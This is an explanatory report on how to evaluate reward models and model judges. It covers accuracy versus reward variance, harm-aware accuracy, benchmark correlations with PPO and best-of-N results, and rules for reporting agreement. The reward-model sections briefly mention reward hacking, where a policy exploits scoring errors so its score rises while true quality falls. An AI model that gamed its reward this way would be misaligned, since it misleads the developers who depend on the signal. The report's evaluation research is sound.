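A company that wants to publish the rate for a single model needs a judge that makes as many false alarms as it misses cases, because the estimated rate is then correct. The erratic labeller meets this condition, although it has the lowest F1 and correlation of the three. The company would not choose it using any of the metrics in the table, and its estimate would be wrong for a model with a different true rate.

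## Training experiments with reward models

Unlike a model judge, which only evaluates other models, a reward model is used to train one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. As with judges, the best test of a metric is how well the reward model it selects works in practice, so researchers would ideally train a policy with each reward model and compare the policies. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this approach as expensive, noisy and dependent on choices such as the learning algorithm. Developers therefore usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy. A few studies have measured both ranking accuracy and policy quality, and the more accurate reward model often did not produce the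 better policy.

### Pairs and sets of four

Class imbalance explains many of the reversals in earlier sections, but it matters little here because every pair has one winner. Guessing is 50% accurate on pairs and 25% accurate when the task is to pick the one correct response out of four.

The number of options still affects the score. Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly. To pick the correct response from a set of four, it has to score that response above each of the three wrong ones. If its errors are independent, it will succeed about 73% of the time (0.9³). Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because all three comparisons use the same score for the correct response, and if that score is too low, the model can get all three wrong. If every score has the same amount of normally distributed noise, the model will succeed about 78% of the time.

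*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. Most of the benchmark uses sets of four responses, whereas the original RewardBench uses pairs. Reward models score about 20 points lower on the new version. Malik and colleagues emphasize that their prompts are new and difficult, but the change from pairs to sets of four could alone cause a drop of that size. One of their reward models scored 85.9% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RewardBench 2. A model with an 85.9% chance of ranking the correct response above each of three wrong ones would rank it first about 63% of the time (0.859 cubed) if the comparisons were independent.

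In one area of RewardBench 2, grading also depends on the size of score gaps. Its questions have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model gets full credit only if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among correct answers.

### Why a perfect ranking can lead to slow learning

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and the performance of the resulting policies. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason. Policy-gradient training raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average and lowers the probability of the rest.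 If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same score, each training step changes the policy very little.

Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not their variance. In the following example, a policy writes an excellent, a fair or a poor response with equal probability, and almost never writes gibberish.

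| Response | True reward | Compressed reward model | Swapped reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Gibberish | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The compressed model ranks all six pairs correctly. The swapped model reverses "fair" and "poor", so its accuracy is 83%. Both models' rewards range from −1 to 1, but most of the compressed model's range separates gibberish from everything else. The compressed model's reward variance is 0.0017, compared with 0.167 for the swapped model.

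The effect on learning is easy to calculate if each response has its own adjustable logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability. Training changes each logit at a rate equal to

probability × (score − average score).

The policy's average true reward therefore rises at a rate equal to the sum, over all responses, of

probability² × (true reward − average true reward) × (score − average score).

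For the compressed model, this is (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05) / 9 = 0.0056. For the swapped model, it is (0.5 × 0.5) / 9 = 0.028, so the less accurate reward model initially improves the policy five times as fast.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that misranks nearly every pair. For example, 100 responses form 4,950 pairs, only 99 of which include the best response. A reward model that scores the best response far above the others, but ranks the others in reverse, is only 2% accurate but still pushes the policy towards the best response.

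Accuracy still has value despite these proofs. Razin and colleagues stress that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well and others badly. Errors also become more dangerous in long training runs because they may lead to reward hacking, where the policy learns to exploit them and its score rises while the true reward falls.

### Experiments on reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models. They used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, as the true reward. Five reward models learned from ArmoRM's preferences between pairs of responses, each with a different mixture of pairs from the policy itself and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and responses. A sixth ranked responses the same way as the true reward but with smaller gaps between scores. The researchers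 put all the rewards on the same scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% policy pairs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |
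| True reward | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In about the first two passes through the training prompts, one of the five learned reward models even did better than the true reward, which has lower variance than any of them. With longer training, the policies that used learned reward models stopped improving sooner, and their true reward could start to fall.

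After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative correlations need some care because they come from only six reward models, and the researchers built one of these, the compressed model, to be accurate and slow. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the other five identically, so without the compressed model the experiment could not have shown that variance was the better guide. The experiment is good evidence that a perfect ranking is not enough, but weaker evidence about the reward models that developers normally choose between.

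The ranking of the same five models depends on which responses are used to measure accuracy. The model trained only on policy pairs is the most accurate on the policy's responses and the least accurate on UltraFeedback responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's own responses worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

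High reward variance does not guarantee a large rise in true reward either. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own scores. Because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model also differed between policies, which a single leaderboard cannot show.

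### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance describes all of a reward model's scores together, and ranking accuracy counts every error equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) instead classify individual errors by their effect on policy-gradient training. They define an error as any difference between the reward model's score and the true reward.

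| Error | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong score that is below the policy's average score | Benign | The response generally does not become more likely |
| A wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes | Benign | A response's influence on training is proportional to its probability |
| A low score for a mediocre response | Can be beneficial | The policy does not settle for the mediocre response |
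| A higher score for a bad response than for the best one | Harmful | Training can lead to reward hacking |
| A middling score for a bad but common response | Harmful | The policy may get stuck on the bad response |

The beneficial case is the most surprising. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, a policy has five possible responses. It writes the best one 5% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time, and each of three bad ones 15% of the time. The true rewards are 1 for the best response, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for each bad one, so the policy's average reward is zero. If training uses the true reward, the mediocre response's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the best response's at only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The policy soon writes the mediocre response nearly every time, so it takes a long time to move on to the best one.

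If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1, the average score falls to −0.9. The best response's logit then rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, while the mediocre response's falls at a rate of 0.05, so the policy goes straight to the best response. This reward model works better than the true reward, even though it correctly ranks only four of the seven pairs with different true rewards (those that include the best response), an accuracy of 57%.

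Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by a mediocre response can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start of training. The proof assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact calculation of each training step. It also assumes that making one response more likely does not directly affect the logits of the others. If the mediocre and best responses are similar, learning one may help the policy learn the other.

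Shang and colleagues showed the same effect in a real language model by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. A partial-credit reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and an all-or-nothing reward gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. However, the all-or-nothing reward was less dependable. In the setting the paper highlights, it taught both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

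### Harm-aware accuracy

Researchers seldom know the true reward, so they cannot sort every error into these categories. They can, however, check whether a score is below the policy's average, and Shang and colleagues use this to define harm-aware accuracy. Each example has a preferred response and one or more rejected ones. The reward model is right on an example if either

- the preferred response scores higher than every rejected one, as in ordinary ranking accuracy, or
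- every rejected response scores below the average score of the policy's own responses to that prompt.

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response a reward of 0.2 and the rejected response 0.3. This error does not count if the policy's responses average 0.5, because training would generally make neither response more likely, but it does count if they average 0.1. By design, the same reward model can therefore have different harm-aware accuracies for different policies.

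Shang and colleagues tested the metric with four language models and 13 public reward models. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 156 training runs, and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. They estimated the policy's average score from ten responses to each of 500 training prompts.

The next table is calculated from the printed averages. It shows the Spearman correlation between each metric and the gain in true reward. The "gain lost" is the percentage by which the gain from the metric's top-ranked reward model falls short of the largest gain among the 13 models.

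| Language model | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, accuracy | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy usually predicts better, but all the correlations are below 0.4 before rounding, and both are negative for OLMo. With 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation has to be about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so none of these is clearly different from zero. The two metrics never differ by more than 0.004 for Qwen, the only one of the four without instruction training. Few rejected responses probably scored below the average of its initial responses, because that average was so low.

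The choice of metric reverses the order of the top two reward models for three of the four language models. OffsetBias, with 8 billion parameters, scores higher than GRM, with 3 billion, on ordinary accuracy (0.864 vs. 0.850). GRM scores higher on harm-aware accuracy for both Llama models and OLMo. GRM produced the larger gain for the Llama models, but OffsetBias did for OLMo. These reversals depend on very few examples. GRM is ahead by two of the 500 prompts for the larger Llama model and by one for OLMo.

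Neither metric predicted the worst failures. InternLM2-1.8B had an accuracy of 0.828 and was the best of the 13 reward models for OLMo, but when it was used to train the smaller Llama model, a GPT-4 judge preferred that model's new responses to its original ones less than 1% of the time. InternLM2's harm-aware accuracy was almost the same for both models (0.854 for OLMo and 0.850 for the smaller Llama). RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate of the 13 but gave the second-largest gain for both the larger Llama model and OLMo.

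Accuracy predicted the gain in true reward less well when it was measured on prompts from outside the training set. For the larger Llama model, the correlation between the two was 0.14 on UltraFeedback prompts from the training set, but −0.24 on RewardBench 2 prompts. Shang and colleagues relabelled both sets with ArmoRM, so different labellers cannot explain the drop.

### Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

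RewardBench 2 scores are much better at predicting how well reward models perform in a simpler use, best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one, without any further training. Malik and colleagues had the open language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each prompt in seven sets of tasks, then had 113 reward models each pick one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on these tasks was 0.87.

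They also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. The next table shows five of the 17. The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column. Before PPO, Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
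|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The first reward model has the highest benchmark score of the 17 and the best result in best-of-16 selection, but it hardly improved the policy. The fourth scores 23 points lower on the benchmark, yet it raised the policy's score by six points.

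The type of correlation changes how well the benchmark appears to predict the PPO results. Across all 17 reward models, the Pearson correlation between the benchmark score and the score after PPO is 0.72, while the Spearman correlation is −0.04. Most of the Pearson correlation comes from the reward model in the last row of the table, and without that model it falls to 0.21. The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but it is little help in choosing among the others. When the same 17 reward models are used for best-of-16 selection instead of PPO, the Spearman correlation is 0.79.

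Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning require different things of a reward model. Best-of-N selection depends only on which response scores highest, so small gaps between scores do no harm, and Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. In the earlier example, if the policy writes two responses and the reward model picks one, the average true reward is 0.72 with the compressed model and 0.61 with the swapped one. In reinforcement learning, however, training initially progresses five times as fast with the swapped model. Reinforcement learning also changes the policy's responses, so a reward model that ranks the original responses well may later have to score responses of a kind it handles badly.

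Malik and colleagues attribute much of the difference to lineage, meaning whether the reward model and the policy started from the same or closely related models. All 17 reward models derive from Llama 3.1 8B, but three started from Meta's instruction-trained version and the others from Tulu models. PPO with those three gave final scores between 54.5 and 56.4, while PPO with the nine good reward models that had Tulu lineage and matching training prompts gave scores between 59.5 and 60.7. The gap remained when the researchers changed one of the main training settings. Poor ranking of the original policy's responses is unlikely to explain the gap, because the same three reward models were the best at choosing among Tulu's responses.

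The evidence for lineage is narrow, since all three outsiders started from the same model. Shang and colleagues' results also do not fit a simple rule. GRM, which comes from the Llama family, was the best reward model for both Llama models but also for Qwen, and InternLM2-1.8B was the best for OLMo. They measured success by ArmoRM's score rather than by performance on a set of tasks, which may explain part of the conflict.

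A developer who wants to pick the best of several finished responses therefore has good reason to trust an accuracy benchmark. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to train a reward model from their own policy, using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, rather than download that model. They consider a good benchmark score necessary but not sufficient. In the other study, however, RM-Gemma-2B succeeded with two policies despite scoring 30.6 on RewardBench 2, which suggests that a good score may not always be necessary.

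The correlation of 0.87 also depends on the model that wrote the responses. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. They used a weaker model so that the responses would vary in quality.

### A benchmark for personal preferences

In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), both responses in a pair are meant to be good, but only one meets a particular user's needs. The highest accuracy in any of its three subject areas was 75.94%. A language model given the user's criteria reached 98% to 99%, so the pairs have clear answers.

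Ma and colleagues argue that their benchmark also predicts how well reward models work in practice. They used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and PPO, with a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters, and compared the resulting rankings with the benchmark's. The rankings appear to agree extremely well by one metric but poorly by another.

| Use | NDCG | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
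| Best of 16 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| PPO | 0.93 | 0.37 |

NDCG, or normalized discounted cumulative gain, gives most of its weight to the top of a ranking. In the version used here, the best reward model gets 63 points, the second-best 31 and the worst 1, and a model's points count for less the lower the benchmark ranks it. The score is the total divided by the total for a perfect ranking.

A high NDCG is easy to get with these weights. A random ranking of six models averages 0.70, and a reversed one still gets 0.50. Any ranking that puts the right model first scores at least 0.90, and a random ranking puts it first one time in six. The benchmark correctly ranked InternLM2-7B first but ranked InternLM2-1.8B last. That model came second in both uses and was almost level with the best model after PPO (0.329 vs. 0.333). The model the benchmark ranked second produced a policy that scored 0.142, barely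 above the untrained policy's 0.136.

The two older benchmarks in the comparison had NDCGs between 0.66 and 0.70, about what chance would give, so the new one did better at finding the winner. But six reward models are too few to establish that it predicts the results in general. Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, based on hundreds of pairs, but these do not reduce the uncertainty from ranking only six models.

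### Reward models in place of people

Razin et al. and Shang et al. both used ArmoRM instead of people to define the true reward. This makes experiments affordable and lets researchers calculate accuracy exactly, but the results may depend on the choice of reward model.

Shang and colleagues repeated their experiment on the smaller Llama model with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B instead of ArmoRM as the true reward, and describe the trends as similar. Harm-aware accuracy again predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but both correlations were much higher. Calculated from the printed averages, the correlation rose from −0.11 to 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and from 0.40 to 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy therefore seems useless for choosing a reward model for this policy when ArmoRM is the true reward, but a good guide when Skywork is.

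Part of the increase may come from shared training. Five of the 13 reward models in the repeated experiment belonged to the same Skywork series as the new true reward and were smaller than it or built on other language models. They could agree with it, and train policies that it scores highly, because they share its biases. Among the other eight, ordinary accuracy still correlates positively with the gain. A third check used a GPT-4 judge to compare each trained policy with the original, while ArmoRM still provided the labels for accuracy. The correlations were about 0 for ordinary accuracy and 0.55 for harm-aware accuracy. The advantage of harm-aware accuracy for this policy therefore looks more dependable than any particular estimate of how well accuracy predicts the gain.

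In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured 12 metrics across 12 domains, trained language models with different reward models, and had volunteers on a large public platform compare the trained models. Using human judgments avoids treating another reward model's scores as the truth, but it is more expensive, which limits how many combinations of reward model and policy anyone can test.

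The policies trained by Razin, Shang, Ma and their respective colleagues had at most about 3 billion parameters, and those trained by Malik and colleagues had 8 billion. Training was also short, with two passes through the prompts in Shang and colleagues' main experiment and six in one of Razin and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy could matter more in longer training, because short runs favour reward models that improve a policy quickly, while longer runs give the policy more time to exploit the reward model's errors.

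Even human judgments of a policy would not reveal every flaw in its reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that human approval is usually both the training signal and the measure of success. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that learns this preference will have high ranking accuracy, and people will also approve of the policy it produces.

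## Surveys of reporting practice and the rules they suggest

Many of the reversals in the earlier sections were found only because a paper had published enough counts for someone else to calculate a second metric. Surveys of the literature suggest that most papers do not publish enough counts to do this.

### What papers report

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 human annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. Its counts imply that 66% of the tasks from 2018–2021 and 58% of those from 2022–2025 had no agreement metric. The paper prints lower figures, 55.7% and 48.3%, because it gives shares of all the metrics listed, and one task can list several. The true rate of omission is lower than the per-task figures, because some tasks had a single annotator or asked people to write free text. In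 the later period, 15% of tasks reported Krippendorff's alpha, 14% Cohen's kappa, 14% Fleiss' kappa (an extension of Scott's pi to several raters) and 7% percent agreement. Papers gave less detail when people were evaluating a model's outputs than when they were building a dataset.

Unlike that audit, *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) recorded whether papers published confusion tables. It covered 29 papers that used language models to select studies for systematic reviews. Relevant studies are usually rare among the studies screened, as violations are in safety monitoring. Only seven papers (24%) published full confusion tables, and another four gave enough information to reconstruct them. Seventeen papers reported accuracy, four reported balanced accuracy and three reported correlation.

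One of the 29 papers compared 18 language models and published all of its counts. Madeyski and colleagues used the counts to show that a model with 96.2% accuracy found none of the 172 relevant articles, while one with 91.8% accuracy found 82. In the published counts, the totals for some models were five articles short because the study had dropped articles that those models failed to classify.

Madeyski and colleagues also re-scored nine language models on 24 software-engineering reviews. The best model by correlation differed from the best model by a weighted version of correlation in 55% of the reviews where both could be calculated. This is one of the few estimates from real data of how often changing the metric changes which model ranks first.

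The weighted version counts every relevant article ten times, so it equals the ordinary correlation on a sample with ten times as many relevant articles. In the 18-model study's largest review, this would raise the base rate from 3.8% to 28%. The disagreement is therefore another effect of the base rate. The weight of ten is a judgment about how much worse it is to miss a relevant article than to read an irrelevant one, but the winner typically changed at a weight of only about 2.7.

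Researchers who test model judges also use many metrics. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, of which 13 reported Cohen's kappa, 11 Pearson or Spearman correlation, five Kendall's tau (another rank correlation) and four intraclass correlation. Thirteen of the 49 had no human expert check the judge. The metrics in studies of neuron explanations are just as varied, and include recall, IoU, correlation, balanced accuracy and AUROC.

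### Why agreement figures from different studies should not be pooled

This variety makes it hard to summarize how well model judges work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared judges with experts using the three most common kinds of metric.

| Metric | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
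| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation (10 Pearson, 3 Spearman) | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

The same number means different things in different rows, so these figures can't be meaningfully averaged, and they don't show that judges did slightly better in the first group than in the second. The next table converts the first two medians for yes/no labels, assuming that judge and expert use the rarer label equally often.

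| Share of the rarer label | Kappa if agreement is 0.83 | Agreement if kappa is 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.96 |

At each of these base rates, a judge with a kappa of 0.78 agrees with the expert more often than a judge with a percent agreement of 0.83. The kappa for a given percent agreement also depends on the number of labels. The lowest percent agreement in the review, 0.66, comes from a task with four labels. If all four were equally common, kappa would be 0.55. On an evenly split yes/no task, a judge would need a percent agreement of 0.77 to reach the same kappa.

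One study in the review reported a percent agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 for the same data. Li and colleagues use it to illustrate how kappa falls when one rating dominates. However, the two figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 0.51. If the ratings were yes/no, that would mean a split of roughly 58 to 42, and kappa would be almost the same as on perfectly balanced data, where an agreement of 0.80 gives a kappa of 0.60. The explanation could still be right if the scale had more than two ratings.

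The reference labels and the sample also differ between studies. One judge's agreement was 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert, but 0.51 when it had to match the majority. Another judge's kappa for validating medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. Li and colleagues decline to calculate a pooled estimate because the metrics measure different aspects of performance. Converting all the results to one metric would require the confusion tables and would not remove the differences in samples and reference labels.

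### A grader that never used one label

Even reporting both percent agreement and kappa can leave a complete failure on one label undetected. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models grade the same 900 responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into fulfilling a harmful request. Each grader labelled every response as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The reference labels were the majority vote of three attempts by one of the eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

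| Grader | Refusal | Evasion | Compliance | Gibberish | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 610 | 239 | 51 | 0 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 591 | 144 | 164 | 1 | 0.74 |

Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the responses, which is better than the 71.6% from labeling every response a refusal. But it never used the label "compliance", so anyone relying on it would report that every attack had failed. Its kappa for compliance against the other three labels combined is zero, and its overall kappa of 0.45 comes entirely from telling refusals and evasions apart.

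Bin Safi proposes an inexpensive check that needs several graders but no human labels.

1. Set aside any grader whose agreement with the reference is no better than that of a program that always gives the most common label.
2. Consider only labels that at least one of the remaining graders gives to 10% or more of the responses.
3. Flag a grader if it uses such a label at most a third as often as the grader with the second-highest count.

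On these responses, the second-highest count for compliance is 164, so the check flags any grader with 54 or fewer. These are Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Excluding poor graders and using the second-highest count both guard against a grader that overuses one label. One small model labelled 48% of another set of responses as compliance, and using its count as the reference would have made the check flag a sound grader.

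The check is weakest when the label is rare. On a fourth set of responses, no grader labelled more than 8.6% as "compliance", so the check did not apply, even though Llama-3.1-8B gave that label to only two of the 41 responses that the reference grader labelled compliance. Lowering the 10% threshold would risk flagging graders over labels such as gibberish, which every grader uses rarely. The check also cannot detect a label that all the graders underuse. When people labelled a sample of the responses in the table, their estimated compliance rate was 28%, compared with the reference grader's 15% on the same items.

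### Seven reporting rules

The surveys and the earlier reversals suggest seven rules for reporting agreement. They combine advice from several sources.

1. Publish the confusion table and explain where the sample's base rate comes from.
2. Score a labeller that always gives the same answer and one that answers at random.
3. Report one metric that depends on the base rate and one that does not.
4. Recalculate precision at the base rate expected in use.
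5. Score people and the model against the same reference labels, and say who provided those labels.
6. Give a confidence interval for performance on the rare class.
7. Choose the main metric in advance and say which decision it is meant to inform.

A confusion table takes little space. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, reports that its model judge agreed with people on 93.1% of 450 answers, with a kappa of 0.86, and that it wrongly accepted 22 answers and wrongly rejected nine. Without the two error counts, readers could not tell that the judge overstated the share of correct answers by 2.9 percentage points.

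With the counts, readers can also recalculate a metric when a study uses an unusual version of its formula. Madeyski and colleagues found one study that had rescaled correlation to run from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. Its scores of 0.64 to 0.77 correspond to 0.28 to 0.53 on the usual scale.

When a study uses more than two labels, each label needs its own figures, with a measure of their uncertainty. In *Architecture Matters* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that look up documents, a model judge agreed with people on 86.5% of 384 responses. But it correctly identified only two of the 13 responses that people had labelled "uncertain correct". The 95% confidence interval for its recall on this label runs from about 4% to 42%, so the judge is unreliable here, but the sample is too small to tell how unreliable. When the researchers merged this label into a broader "correct" category and made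 one similar merger, agreement rose to 88.0%.

Reporting a metric that depends on the base rate alongside one that does not often exposes an imbalance. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) identifies which common metrics belong to each group. The choice of pair still matters. Correlation and balanced accuracy both rank judge A above judge B, so readers of a paper that reported only those two would not learn that F1, kappa and accuracy rank B higher.

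Researchers often break the rule about reference labels without disclosing it. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested model judges on chatbots' replies to simulated users with psychosis. Two people each made 448 yes/no judgments, agreeing with a kappa of 0.80, and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The best model judge had a kappa of 0.75 with the settled labels, which seems to put it just behind a human rater.

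But whenever the two raters disagreed, one of them matched the settled label. On average, a rater therefore disagreed with the settled labels half as often as with the other rater, which implies a kappa of about 0.90. This figure overstates how well a person would match the labels, because the raters' own ratings helped determine them. A held-out third rater would give a fairer baseline, probably between 0.80 and 0.90.

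*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by calculating a judge's kappa with each of three people and comparing the average with the kappa between the people themselves. Of 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those also passed the kappa test, which requires a judge to fall less than one standard deviation below the human average. The number that passes depends heavily on this cut-off, and would be 18 at half a standard deviation and 33 at 1.96.

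Even with the same kind of reference, the metric can change the conclusion. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared their language model with individual annotators as well as with the final labels. The model agreed with individual annotators 74.8% of the time, less than the 79.2% agreement between annotators, but its alpha was slightly higher than theirs (0.60 vs. 0.59).

Reporting who provided the labels can matter more than the choice of metric. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random noise does not explain the gap. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

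### Testing the rules on known reversals

The next table applies the rules to results from the earlier sections. Some of these results are not strictly reversals, because the sample or the reference labels also changed.

| Result | Would a confusion table expose it? | Other rules that help |
|---|---|---|
| A program that marks everything "fine" beats a model judge on percent agreement | Yes | Trivial labellers, paired metrics |
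| Judge A and judge B swap places | Yes | Trivial labellers, paired metrics, named decision |
| Model judges agree on 99.8% of refusal labels, but alpha is 0.40 | Yes | Paired metrics, confidence interval |
| GPT-4 moves above or below the human figure when ties are left out | Yes, if it includes ties | Metric chosen in advance |
| "Animal" has the same recall as "pet" for a neuron that responds to pets | Yes | Trivial labellers |
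| A probe with an AUROC of 0.92 catches no attacks at its threshold | Yes, at that threshold | Named decision |
| Two judges put the weaker model ahead in biology | Only with a table for each model | Confidence interval |
| Top-and-random sampling hides explanations that are too broad | No | Confidence interval |
| GPT-4 seems to beat people at rating commit messages | No | Same reference |
| Forced choices hide which labels people would accept | No | None |
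| A reward-model benchmark has an NDCG of 0.93 but a Spearman correlation of 0.37 | No | Trivial labellers |
| A perfectly accurate reward model teaches slowly | No | None |

When labels are yes/no, a confusion table lets readers calculate any other metric, so they can spot most cases where the choice of metric changes the conclusion. Which metric to prefer still depends on the intended use.

The easiest addition to a report is the score of a trivial labeller. On the golden set for judges A and B, marking everything "fine" gives an accuracy of 0.917, higher than either judge's. For the "pets" neuron, an explanation that fits every image has perfect recall. The reward-model benchmark's NDCG of 0.93 is also less impressive given that a random ranking scores 0.70. Comparing a method's explanations with those it produces for a randomly initialized network applies the same idea to the whole method.

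Sampling effects are harder to catch because a confusion table contains only the items in the sample. A confidence interval helps if it uses only the random inputs. For example, if an explanation wrongly fits none of 25 random inputs, it could still wrongly fit up to 11% of all inputs, at 95% confidence. If the unit is active on only 0.1% of inputs, the explanation could fit more than 100 times as many inputs as it should.

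Pooling labels causes a similar problem, because it removes the disagreement before anyone builds the table. Publishing each person's ratings separately would let readers calculate a held-out-human baseline, but it would not help with forced choices, because the missing information was never collected.

For reward models, a table of correct and incorrect rankings leaves out the size of the score gaps. Developers could also publish the scores their reward model gives to a named policy's responses. Others could then calculate reward variance and, if they had preference labels for the same prompts, harm-aware accuracy. But neither measure reliably predicts which reward model will produce the best policy, so publishing the scores would not replace a training run.

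### Existing guidelines

Several of the rules have long been standard advice in other fields. In 2011, Kottner and colleagues published the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) for health research. The guidelines have 15 items and recommend that authors describe the raters and the sampling, say whether the ratings were independent, report statistical uncertainty and make detailed results available. No item covers trivial labellers or precision at a different base rate.

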